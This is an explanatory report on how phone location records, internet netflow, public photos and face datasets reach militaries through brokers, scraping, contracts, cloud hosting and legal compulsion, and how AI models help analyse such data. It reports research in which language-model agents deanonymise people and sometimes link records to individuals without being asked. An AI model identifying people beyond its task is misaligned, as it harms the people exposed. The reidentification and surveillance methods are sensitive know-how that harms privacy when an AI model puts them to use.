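# How consumer data and commercial AI models reach militaries, and what could limit it

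## What counts as consumer data and how it can reach a military

Consumer data is information people generate when they use civilian products and services, including their phones' locations, the photos and posts they publish, their payments, and their conversations with chatbots. Some of it reaches armed forces as records, and some reaches them less obviously, through artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies built partly from it.

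The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's military intelligence service, is a well-documented case. Wyden (2024), a US senator, described the chain of sales in a letter to the Director of National Intelligence. A person lets an app read their phone's location, and the app's developer sells the records to a data broker, a company that collects or buys personal records and resells them. The broker sells them to a defence contractor, which sells them to the government. DIA told Congress in January 2021 that it paid another agency to buy location data from smartphones around the world. Its staff put the US location data in a separate database. Analysts could search that database only with approval from the agency's lawyers, oversight office and senior leadership, which had been given five times in two and a half years. DIA did not seek warrants for these searches, according to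 Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021).

The phone's owner had agreed to share their location with an app. How does such information get from a civilian product to a military, and which law, contract or company policy could stop it at each step?

### Terms

US agencies call data that anyone can buy "commercially available information". ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defines it as information on sale to the general public. This category only partly overlaps with consumer data. The report's examples of federal contracts and proposals include access to Jane's, a defence reference service, and to a banking directory, neither of which has much to do with consumers. The definition also excludes records that an agency gets by serving a warrant or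 subpoena on a phone company, stolen records, and anything that companies sell only to governments, all of which can be consumer data. The same location record may therefore count as commercially available information or not, depending on how the agency got it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines military AI on its *Frequently asked questions* page as any use of AI in military systems and operations, from autonomous weapons to logistics and intelligence analysis. Consumer data matters most for decision-support systems, which combine data and suggest assessments, targets or actions to military staff. A person still makes the decision, though the ICRC warns that people may rely too heavily on the output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a university review, collects reported cases from the United States, Israel and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

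An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that its developers train on very large amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. An armed force can fine-tune a commercial model on its own reports. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a paper on commercial AI in military intelligence and targeting, describe AI companies already working with militaries in this way.

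Writers sometimes blur these terms. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, a news article about that paper, lists Lavender, an Israeli system that helps to draw up target lists, among the foundation models. Khlaaf and her co-authors state that it is not one. Lavender is therefore evidence about what happens when a military feeds personal records into purpose-built software, but poor evidence about chatbots.

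### Records, datasets, models and computing services

The smallest unit of consumer data that can reach a military is a raw record. Cox (2020), in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, published by Vice's technology site Motherboard, monitored the network traffic of several phone apps, including a Muslim prayer app. The prayer app sent a broker called X-Mode the phone's location, the name of its wifi network, the time and details such as the phone's model, but not the user's name.

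Records reveal more when they are combined into a dataset. The ODNI advisers cited a New York Times project that obtained more than 50 billion location points from the phones of over 12 million Americans. Using some public information, the reporters began attaching names to the data within minutes. They followed President Trump's movements through the phone of one of his Secret Service agents. In a 2026 letter to the Pentagon, members of Congress wrote that commercial location data can show where troops gather and their daily routines, which helps an enemy aim missiles, drones and roadside bombs. Satter (2026) covers the letter in a Reuters report, *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*.

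A trained model carries data in an altered form. Its weights can't be searched for a person the way a table can, and any one record usually changes them only slightly. But *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief (King and Saade, 2026), reports that models can reproduce training data word for word, and that they are more likely to memorise unusual data and data seen late in training. Fine-tuning comes last, so the specialised records that a customer adds are especially exposed.

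Khlaaf and colleagues call foundation models a link between commercial personal data and automated target lists, arguing that information about civilians gives a model surveillance capabilities that a military can use. This mechanism is plausible, but the military uses of commercial models that they cite are largely proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that generated images could help Pentagon computers interpret a battlefield. They do not document a case in which personal data inside a commercial model led to a strike. King and Saade also caution that a model will not necessarily reveal personal details from its training data.

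Companies also supply militaries with storage, processing power, and ready-made AI tools that run on the companies' own servers. The military sends its data to those servers, and the company doesn't have to hand over any consumer records. But the rented capacity can make it practical for the military to keep and search large numbers of personal records it acquired elsewhere.

These differences determine what a remedy can do. When a broker deletes a record, its clients keep the copies they already hold. Deleting the record from a client's dataset does not change a model the client has already trained on it. Researchers have looked for ways to make a model "unlearn" a single data point, but Khlaaf and colleagues cite work in which the update meant to remove the point let an attacker reconstruct it.

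### Training a model on data, and analysing data with a finished model

Suppose an agency holds a year of phone location records for one city. Its engineers could train a model on them, for instance to flag movements that resemble those of people the agency already suspects. Training would change the model's weights, so the model would keep working after the agency deleted the records. An analyst could instead give the records to a finished model and ask which phones had visited two particular addresses. This would not change the weights, and the model could answer even if it had never seen a location record in training.

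Privacy law and rules on the sale of data mainly affect how models are trained, since they govern who may collect personal data and pass it on. King and Saade list web scraping, the platforms' own user data, licensed content, data brokers and users' chats as sources of training data, and they cite their own finding that six major US developers use customers' chats for training by default. There is less public evidence about intelligence agencies' training data. The ODNI advisers wrote only that purchased data "may be useful in building and training artificial intelligence models", which describes a possible use rather than an actual project.

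There is much stronger evidence that the capability to analyze such data exists. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He added that powerful AI can assemble this scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Intelligence officials made a milder version of the argument in ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), acknowledging that data which seems harmless piece by piece can raise significant privacy concerns once analysts apply advanced tools to all of it.

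Surveillance law, agencies' internal procedures and the usage terms in AI companies' contracts could limit how agencies use AI to analyse purchased data. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, argued in a court brief that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from this use. These rules overlap little with rules on training data. An agency could still give a purchased dataset to a model trained without any personal details, and a model would keep any personal details it had memorised even if Congress barred agencies from analysing purchased records.

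Text that a user submits to a consumer chatbot for analysis may become training data for the chatbot's next version. For this reason, Craig Martell, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, warned staff that typing something into a public AI tool was "analogous to a public release of that information".

The other is a US rule on selling Americans' sensitive data in bulk to China and other "countries of concern". Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the presidential order behind it restricted data but ignored the models trained on that data. The Justice Department's final rule, issued soon afterwards, partly answers that objection. Lawyers at Jackson Lewis, an American firm, note that one of the rule's examples of a prohibited transaction involves a chatbot trained on such data. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss explain that supplying AI-generated information can count as selling data if the recipient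 knows the algorithm and can use it to recover the underlying identifiers. On that reading, a model that gained general skill from personal records would fall outside the rule unless those records could be recovered from it.

### Five routes

A military, or another agency acting for it, can buy records from a broker or contractor on the same market that serves advertisers. Because the seller is willing, the sale need not involve a court.

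Scraping uses software to copy what people have posted on public pages. The military either runs the software or pays a firm that does. Downloading an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use, is similar because the developer need not know who took it.

A company can contract with a military to supply a model, an application or engineers. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought commercial AI to the analysis of drone video, began this way. Anthropic's models also reached classified US networks by contract.

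*Cloud hosting.* The military rents storage and computing from a commercial provider and puts its own data there, including any consumer data it has gathered by other means.

A government can legally compel a company to hand over data, either with a warrant or subpoena in a single case or under a law that imposes a standing duty. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets the government compel American communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad.

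A single record can travel by several of these routes. An agency might buy a dataset, store it on a rented server and search it with a model it has under contract, and a different rule would apply at each stage.

### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence is an official or contract document, such as a paper to Congress, a procurement record or the text of a law, or an on-the-record statement by the buyer or seller. A leaked document reported by a news organisation is weaker, because the institution concerned may never authenticate it and readers depend on the journalists' checks. Motherboard, for example, used an internal Secret Service document to establish that the agency was a customer for Locate X, a phone-tracking product. An allegation by officials who do not publish their grounds is weaker still. For example, US officials claim that the Chinese company Alibaba passes customer data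 to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and Alibaba denies it. The weakest evidence is inference from law or capability, such as concluding that a state obtains data because it could demand the data, or processes data because its software could.

Khlaaf, an expert outside government, told Defense One that Israel was drawing on WhatsApp metadata and Google Photos in Gaza. She did not say how Israel obtained the data. Without a supporting document, an expert's statement like this should carry no more weight than an official's.

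| Route | State | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | United States | DIA's paper to Congress on phone locations | Official document |
| Purchase | Unnamed adversaries of the United States | US Central Command letter about threat reports | Allegation by officials |
| Scraping | United States | Federal contract listing for a Coast Guard tool that collects open-source data | Contract document |
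| Contract | United States | Anthropic's statement on Claude in classified networks | Official company statement |
| Contract | China | PLA contract notices naming private suppliers | Contract document |
| Cloud hosting | United States | Pentagon cloud contracts with large technology companies | Contract document |
| Cloud hosting | Israel | Leaked files on intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud | Leaked document |
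| Legal compulsion | United States | Section 702 | Official document |
| Legal compulsion | China | 2017 intelligence law that obliges organisations to assist the state | Inference from law |

Each claim needs its own grade, because one story may contain several. US Special Operations Command confirmed to Cox in 2020 that it had bought access to Locate X for missions overseas, so the purchase is well established. The claim that users could identify the phones' owners rests on the word of a former employee of the vendor, and Cox knew of no specific operation that had used the data. The Central Command letter is an official document, and it proves that the command received reports of adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil U.S. personnel". But it names no adversary and describes no attack, and legislators who asked the military for more information did not get it.

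Grading is needed because government agencies and companies withhold information. Wyden learned in March 2021 that the National Security Agency was buying records of Americans' internet use. The information was unclassified, but the Pentagon refused to clear it for release. The public learned of it almost three years later, after Wyden had blocked the nomination of the agency's next director. X-Mode's lawyers told Wyden's office that the firm sold American phone data to military customers through contractors, but cited non-disclosure agreements and would not name them. Several developers whose apps supplied data to X-Mode told Cox that they did not know about the military sales. AI developers are also reluctant to disclose what data they train on.

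The intelligence agencies may not know the full extent of the commercial data they acquire. The ODNI advisers' first recommendation was that the agencies catalogue this data, and the advisers noted that earlier attempts to identify it from procurement files had failed. In 2024 ODNI announced that it had issued guidance for such a catalogue, to be accessible within the government.

This makes a lack of public evidence hard to interpret and distorts comparisons between countries. The United States posts many of its contracts on a searchable website, and its senators can hold up an appointment until an agency answers a question. A military under a more closed government may buy just as much data and leave no public trace, so the number of American entries in the table partly reflects how much the United States discloses.

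## Buying phone and web records from data brokers

### From a phone to a military analyst

A weather app might record that a phone was at a particular latitude and longitude at 8.15 in the morning, because the owner once tapped a button allowing the app to use the phone's location. Like the prayer app's records, this record can include the phone's model and wifi network but not the owner's name. It can also include the advertising ID, a number that Apple's and Google's operating systems assign to each phone so that advertisers can recognise it across apps.

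Some developers earn money by building a broker's code into their apps. The code sends the record straight to the broker. Input, a technology news site, reported that X-Mode, the broker that collected the prayer app's data, suggested an app with 50,000 daily users could earn $1,500 a month, or three cents per user. Other records leave the phone through advertising auctions. When an app has an advertising space to fill, its software sends a description of the phone, sometimes with a location, to companies that bid for the space within a fraction of a second. The companies that lose the auction also receive the description and can keep it.

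In a letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, Wyden and Harrigan (2026), a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman, described the advertising ID as the main link between auction data and the data that brokers' code collects. A broker that sorts its records by this ID gets one location trail for each phone. Over a few weeks, that trail shows where the owner sleeps, works and worships. Intelligence staff call the study of such routines pattern-of-life analysis.

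Brokers also supply each other. Vice's *Military Unit That Conducts Drone Strikes Bought Location Data From Ordinary Apps* draws on an internal Department of Homeland Security document to describe the supply chain behind Locate X, the tool that US Special Operations Command bought. A broker called Venntel combined data from 80,000 apps. Babel Street, which sells Locate X, hosted Venntel's data on its own platform, at a higher price and with tighter limits on access. Vice and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK linked Venntel's supply to a company called Predicio. Vice found that Predicio was getting data from Salaat First, a prayer-time app with more than 10 million downloads, and Google then banned Predicio from its app store.

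Each sale takes the record further from what the user agreed to. Vice looked at a spirit-level app whose opening notice said it might collect anonymous location data for tailored advertising and for research on traffic and crowds, but did not mention military contractors.

The analyst at the end of the chain sees these records on a map. A former Babel Street employee told Vice that a Locate X user can draw a shape on the map, see every device the company has recorded inside it, and trace where else any of them has been. The 8.15 record is now one dot in a phone's history, shown alongside those of every other recorded phone nearby.

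### What the US military has bought

Cox reported in November 2020 that Special Operations Command had subscribed to Locate X, which procurement records and the command itself confirmed. The best-known part of the story, that the command bought data from the prayer app Muslim Pro, has weaker support. Cox reported that the command bought Locate X from Babel Street, while Muslim Pro, which had over 98 million downloads according to its website, sent its data to X-Mode, which sold to military contractors. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a 2026 legal analysis, states that the command bought location data harvested from Muslim Pro, and Axios' *U.S. military buys app tracking data from private services* (2020) also conflated the app with the Locate X purchase.

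Muslim Pro said after the report that it would stop sharing data with X-Mode. Its statement, in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Muslim Pro responds to concerns about the sale of user data*, relayed X-Mode's assurance that it had stopped working with two defence contractors, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Systems & Technology Research, long before the app signed up. The assurance covers only those two firms, and X-Mode's lawyers refused to tell Wyden's office which contractors it did supply. The evidence therefore shows that prayer-app records reached a broker with military customers, but it is only an inference that any soldier looked at them.

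An official memo that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sent to Wyden on 15 January 2021 documents its purchase of phone data. Nextgov reported that the data was not separated by country when it reached DIA, and that the agency filtered out the American phones afterwards. DIA therefore bought Americans' records before any rule about approvals applied to them. According to Vice, the Wall Street Journal traced the data to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency programme that got it directly from apps. If that press report is correct, the supply chain was shorter than the one Wyden described.

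In letters that Wyden released in January 2024, Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, acknowledged that defence organisations other than DIA also bought location data from phones inside the United States. General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote that his agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in use in the country. The NSA did buy Americans' netflow, a record of which computers exchanged internet traffic, without the content.

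Other parts of the military bought netflow through Augury, a tool from the cybersecurity firm Team Cymru. Vice reported in September 2022 that the Navy, the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for access. According to the seller's description in a procurement record, Augury has over 550 collection points worldwide and adds at least 100 billion new records a day. Internet providers give Team Cymru the netflow in return for information about hacking threats. A source who knew the trade told Vice that the providers' customers almost certainly don't know this.

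Contract documents confirm these purchases but don't establish what the buyers could see. The record for a Navy purchase also lists web addresses visited, cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) and packet captures (copies of the traffic itself). Team Cymru did not directly answer Vice's question about whether Augury held such material. It said that customers could search only a limited sample, that the platform had no subscriber information, and that the results did not show anyone's pattern of life. A website describing the tool had said it covered 93% of internet traffic. Wyden also passed on a whistleblower's allegation that the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had bought some communications content. The Navy replied that the service used netflow for counterintelligence and did not need a warrant for it.

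The drone unit is the 132d Wing of the Iowa Air National Guard, which carries out strikes with Reaper drones. Vice reported in March 2021 that the wing had bought a year's access to Locate X for just over $35,000. The price comes from procurement records, and a Guard spokeswoman confirmed the purchase. She said it would support missions overseas but declined to say how. The wing also has an intelligence group, which could use the tool for ordinary intelligence work, and Vice did not identify any strike that relied on the data.

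### Why a trail without a name still identifies someone

De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records (cited in Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*).

A few known places and times can be enough to pick out one person's phone in a broker's data. In 2024 a US broker gave an international group of journalists a free sample of 3 billion location points from 11 million devices, about 270 points per device. Suppose someone knows three places where one of the owners was, and roughly when, and that one phone in a thousand was near each place at the time. The first place narrows 11 million phones to 11,000. If people's movements were unrelated to each other, the second would narrow them to 11, and after the third there would be only about one chance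 in ninety that any other phone matched.

People's movements are related. Neighbours catch the same train and use the same shops. If each new place ruled out only nine in ten of the remaining phones, the 11,000 would shrink to 1,100, then 110, and 11 would still be left after the fourth place. The 95% result means that most real routines overlap much less than that.

After singling out a trail, someone still has to link it to outside information to identify its owner. A home address is often enough. A former Venntel employee told Vice that a search on one house would bring up only three or four signals.

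Removing user ID numbers from GPS trip data gives limited protection, according to *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025). The paper presents a method for regrouping separate trips by traveller without those numbers. The method uses no outside information, only assumptions about the daily habits of city residents, and may work less well on people who travel irregularly.

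### What language models add

None of this requires a language model. The next step, connecting an anonymous trail to a name, took a skilled investigator hours, and that protected most people. Recent studies measure how much language models reduce that effort.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, summarised each person's posts, and gave the summary to an agent, a language model that can search the web on its own. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. In a larger test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts, while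 an older statistical method found 0.1%.

A larger pool of candidates made accounts harder to find, but only gradually. With 90% of answers right, the share of accounts found fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000, and the researchers project about 27% for 100 million. They warn that they may have overestimated the share an attacker would find, because people who publish a link between their accounts may not have been trying to hide. In nearly all their tests, the right person was also certain to be in the pool. An agency may be looking for someone who is not in its data, in which case every match is false.

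The same approach worked on deliberately redacted documents. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works using ordinary commercial tools. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews and judged that they had found 9 of the people, with 2 wrong answers, but they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

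*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on structured records, which are closer to what a broker sells. It revisited a well-known case in which researchers had identified people in film ratings that Netflix released without names. When the attacker knew least about each person, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In a separate test, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. An analyst who asks only for a summary of records could therefore get a name as well.

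An earlier attack on movement data used four hand-written rules and a single lookup. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) replaces it with an agent that can draw on the whole web. These attacks used to require someone who could process the data and investigate using public sources, but the agent supplies much of that skill.

Language models can also infer things that people never stated. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models posts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by 1,992 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from their popularity in partisan forums. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, on which random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. From a single text, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.647 on Debate.org and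 0.624 on Reddit. Combining its most confident guesses about each person, using only posts on non-political topics, raised the scores to 0.685 and 0.799. Debates about religion were almost as revealing as debates about politics, but posts about sport or music were much less so.

The Reddit users were committed partisans, so ordinary people would be harder to classify. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Even at the best of these non-political scores, about one label in five would be wrong, or about 200,000 errors in a million people.

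Language models could change how analysts search purchased data, according to an analysis in Just Security. Older intelligence software, such as Palantir's, mostly joined databases through something they shared, such as a name or phone number. A language model can read reports and posts directly, so an analyst could start from a trait, such as an opinion, and ask for everyone who seems to have it. The analysis adds that analysts might rely too heavily on the output because they may expect more blame for ignoring a true flag than for acting on a false one. This is an argument about what the military could do. The published experiments used forum posts, interviews, film ratings and civilian travel data, and none tested a military system.

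### The case for buying, and the critics' answer

In the letters that Wyden released, Moultrie wrote that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data "equally available for purchase to foreign adversaries, U.S. companies, and private persons". He pointed to procedures approved by the Attorney General, and to extra restrictions on storing and searching data that contains a lot of information about Americans. Nakasone wrote that netflow is critical to protecting US military contractors from hackers, and that the NSA uses technical filters to limit what it collects about Americans.

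Buying is also quick and cheap. In internal documents published in 404 Media's *U.S. Counterintel Buys Access to the Backbone of the Internet*, staff at the military's counterintelligence agency wrote that the NSA or another agency could take days to answer a request, while attacks on defence contractors continued. They estimated that installing their own collection equipment around the world would cost "substantially more" than a subscription.

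Critics reply that the seller had no right to the data. Wyden relied on a 2024 case against X-Mode by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US privacy regulator. In his reading, a broker may sell location data for national security use only if the phone's owner knew of that use and agreed to it. After seven years of investigating the industry, he knew of no company that warned phone owners of this. Mana Azarmi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nextgov that agencies should not be able to buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The critics also doubt the internal safeguards. Moultrie acknowledged that no inspector general had reviewed the purchases of phone and internet records, and a 2024 policy framework lets each agency judge which of its purchased data is sensitive.

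Moultrie's claim that the data is equally available to other buyers is strongest for phone locations. It is weaker for Augury, since Vice found that some private customers seemed to get fewer types of data than the government's procurement records list. The remaining disagreement is over whether protection should depend on how the state obtained a record or on what the record reveals. Moultrie's position depends on how the state obtained it, because the military pays a willing seller and compels nobody. The critics argue that a year of someone's movements is equally intrusive whether the state buys or compels the record, and that a purchase can cover millions of people whom no judge would have allowed the government to track.

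### Hostile use of the same market

The Pentagon's opponents can also buy data from brokers. In April 2026 Wyden's office asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, whether it had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target its personnel, and the command said it had. Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress from both parties published the answer on 28 May, calling it the first Pentagon confirmation of such targeting in an active war zone.

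This remains an allegation by officials because the command has not released the reports, and some of them may concern only surveillance. But the command took the reports seriously enough to send the staff who protect its bases warnings and assessments of what adversaries could do with the data.

The evidence that the market makes such targeting possible is older and firmer. In 2016 a contractor showed senior special operations officers that commercial data could be used to track phones from American bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for US and allied forces. In 2024 journalists received a free sample of data on 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany, and they tracked some of the owners off base.

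The command's answers also show that the military had done little about its own phones. It did not ban personal smartphones. On government phones it had turned off personalised advertising, but users could still change the setting that covers ad-targeting information. The armed services have since disabled advertising IDs on government devices, though the Air Force did so only in late July 2026. The Army told Reuters that it had blocked them by default on phones since at least February (*US military turns off location trackers on devices*, The Jerusalem Post, carrying the Reuters report). Zach Edwards, who runs a privacy technology company, welcomed the change but told Reuters that trackers could still combine a phone's technical details with network data.

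Location data from military sites has stayed on sale, and Wyden and Harrigan suggested three possible reasons in September 2026. Some units may not have fully disabled the IDs, brokers may be able to recognise phones without them, or the data may come from personal phones that troops and contractors carry onto bases. The GPS study makes the second reason plausible. To find out, Wyden and Harrigan asked the inspector general to look for phones at American bases in the location data that the Pentagon and other agencies had already bought.

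## Photos, posts and scans as training data for military models

Analysts look people up in a broker's location records. They can search photos the same way, but photos can also be used to train models. Training on millions of holiday photos can make a neural network better at recognising things that none of the photos showed, including tanks.

### How a network learns from everyday photos

Developers usually build an image model in two stages. They first pretrain a network on a very large collection of pictures, from which it learns general visual features such as edges, textures and the outlines of objects. They then fine-tune it for a particular task on a much smaller collection, usually labelled by hand.

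*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that Meta, the owner of Instagram, pretrained mostly on consumer photos. Meta started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, then used software to group similar pictures and sample evenly across the groups. This left 1.689 billion pictures covering a wide range of subjects.

Training did not require anyone to label these pictures. Software cuts each one into two large crops and eight small ones and passes them through two copies of the network, which engineers call the student and the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. From a small crop, perhaps a dog's ear, the student must produce the same numerical description that the teacher produces from a large crop showing most of the dog. It can do this reliably only once it has picked up what dogs look like. The student must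 also match the teacher's description of small square patches that the software has hidden from it. Training reduces this total:

error = crop mismatch + patch mismatch + 0.1 × bunching penalty

The bunching penalty grows when different pictures get similar descriptions, which discourages the network from describing everything in the same way.

The finished network has 6.7 billion weights. Engineers can freeze them all and train only a small extra network that turns the descriptions into an answer, such as "vehicle, upper left". This takes relatively few labelled examples, because the small network has few weights to set and the descriptions already separate a vehicle from the trees behind it. They can also fine-tune the main weights.

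### What carries over to aerial and battlefield images

Siméoni and colleagues tested how well everyday photos prepare a network for overhead images. They compared the Instagram-trained model on civilian tasks with a model of the same size that they trained on 493 million satellite images. The Instagram-trained model was slightly better at classifying overhead images (an average score of 81.6 against 81.1) and at marking which pixels belonged to a crop or a solar panel (75.9 against 75.0). It was clearly better at detecting objects in one set of aerial images (80.5 against 76.6). The satellite-trained model was better at estimating tree height, which depends on the physics of a particular sensor.

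The Instagram model was trained on over three times as many different images and for about ten times as many steps. The comparison therefore shows that everyday photos can prepare a network to analyze overhead images, but not that they are better than an equal number of satellite images. *DINO Soars* (2026) also relies on this carryover from everyday photos, using DINOv3 to label regions of aerial images without training on any aerial images.

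Military researchers have used this kind of model too. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence division, fine-tuned a detector built on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They trained it to find and tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, such as the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier. They measured it by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted if the box the detector drew around the vehicle overlapped enough with the correct one. The detector scored 62.9 when trained on eight real photos of each type of vehicle, 120 in all, and 83.1 when trained on 24 of each.

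These results make the task look easier than it would be in the field. The researchers used another 150 real photos to choose the best version of each detector. They scraped all the photos from the web, and most were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find. They did not test a detector without pretraining, so it is unclear how much the everyday photos contributed to the scores.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) describes a harder test. Researchers from TNO, arms companies including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, and other research institutes tested ready-made detectors, trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of footage from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The footage included tanks, troop carriers, cars and people, some partly hidden by trees or rain.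 It had never been public, so it could not have been in any detector's pretraining data. The detectors only had to find each object and label it as a person or a vehicle.

The best detector scored 29.3 overall, while the best score on footage shot from the air was 18.7. Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best aerial score to 27.1 but made the detectors worse on ground-level footage. Under a stricter version of the measure, no detector scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air, whereas every ready-made detector scored at least 58 on people who filled a large part of the frame.

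The scores may be somewhat too low. Some detectors drew a box around a tank but left out the gun barrel, which lowered the overlap. Liezenga and colleagues doubted whether that would matter in practice, but still concluded that training on military images is "crucial".

The two studies differ mainly in what the detectors had to handle. A detector that had already learned shapes and outlines from everyday photos could learn to tell a Leopard tank from an Abrams with a few dozen more photos. The detectors were much weaker on vehicles seen from above and only a few pixels wide. Everyday photos therefore reduce the number of military images that an armed force needs, but it still needs footage from its own sensors.

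### Public face datasets

A face recognition network turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. Training it requires photos of many people, ideally several of each person, and photo-sharing sites and celebrity pages supply them.

Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, an investigation published on the website Exposing.ai, traced the MegaFace dataset to the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2014, researchers including staff from Yahoo, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, and a unit of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, released almost 100 million Flickr photos. The photos carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. The University of Washington then searched this release for faces. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016) describes an early version with a million photos of more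 than 690,000 people. These people served as "distractors", strangers among whom a face recognition system had to find the right person. The larger training set had 4.75 million faces from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users. According to Harvey, 69% of the photos carried licences that prohibited commercial use, and the dataset credited none of the photographers.

The New York Times reported that the US defence contractor Northrop Grumman and In-Q-Tel were among those that downloaded MegaFace. Harvey also found download requests from a Romanian military academy, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. This is good evidence of interest because it comes from records released under freedom of information law. But a download or request does not show what anyone did with the faces.

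The evidence of military use is firmer for MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million web images of nearly 100,000 people that Microsoft Research published in 2016. Many were actors, but Harvey's *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* (2021) also found about 800 journalists, as well as activists and academics. Researchers linked to Microsoft's Asian laboratory and to China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, used the images in a joint paper on working out the lighting in a photo from the highlights on a face. The paper documents both the dataset and the affiliation, but it is basic research with possible uses in 3D face recognition and does not show that the PLA trained an operational system on the photos.

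Microsoft closed the dataset's website in the first half of 2019, after Harvey and the Financial Times investigated it. Microsoft said this was because "the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). The files reappeared on a file-sharing service in June, and people had downloaded them 44 times by 10 June. That autumn, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version for a competition with prize money from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Microsoft researchers still used the dataset in a paper that November.

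Later studies suggest that withdrawal reduced open use slowly, if at all. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a finding that papers published months after the withdrawals used MS-Celeb-1M and another withdrawn dataset hundreds of times. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, down from 21 in an earlier count, though the two counts may have used different search methods. Major computer vision conferences now caution researchers against using withdrawn data, according to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), but people still redistribute the old datasets. Copies of MegaFace also continued to circulate after its removal, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Withdrawal also did not affect models that users had already trained on the data.

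These datasets probably mattered most to groups without their own collections of face images. Zhu, Lu and colleagues, who built a larger public dataset called WebFace260M, estimated that around 50% of MS-Celeb-1M was errors. They compared it with the private collections of Google, which had trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, and Facebook, which had used 500 million faces. A military that works with a large technology company needs a public dataset less than a university or a small state does.

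### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of the American company Clearview AI, also requested MegaFace. But Clearview's main asset is its own collection of face photos, which it copies from websites and social networks. It sells searches of this collection to police forces and other state bodies. A customer submits a photo of an unknown person, and the software finds the most similar faces in the collection. Clearview's photos are therefore mainly a reference library, and people can be found because their own photos are in it.

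In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Clearview offered its service to Ukraine's defence ministry. Ton-That wrote that it could identify the dead more easily than fingerprints could, even when a face was injured, and suggested using it to reunite families and detect Russian operatives. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that over 2 billion of the 10 billion photos Clearview then held came from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so the service would let Ukraine search photos that Russians had posted themselves.

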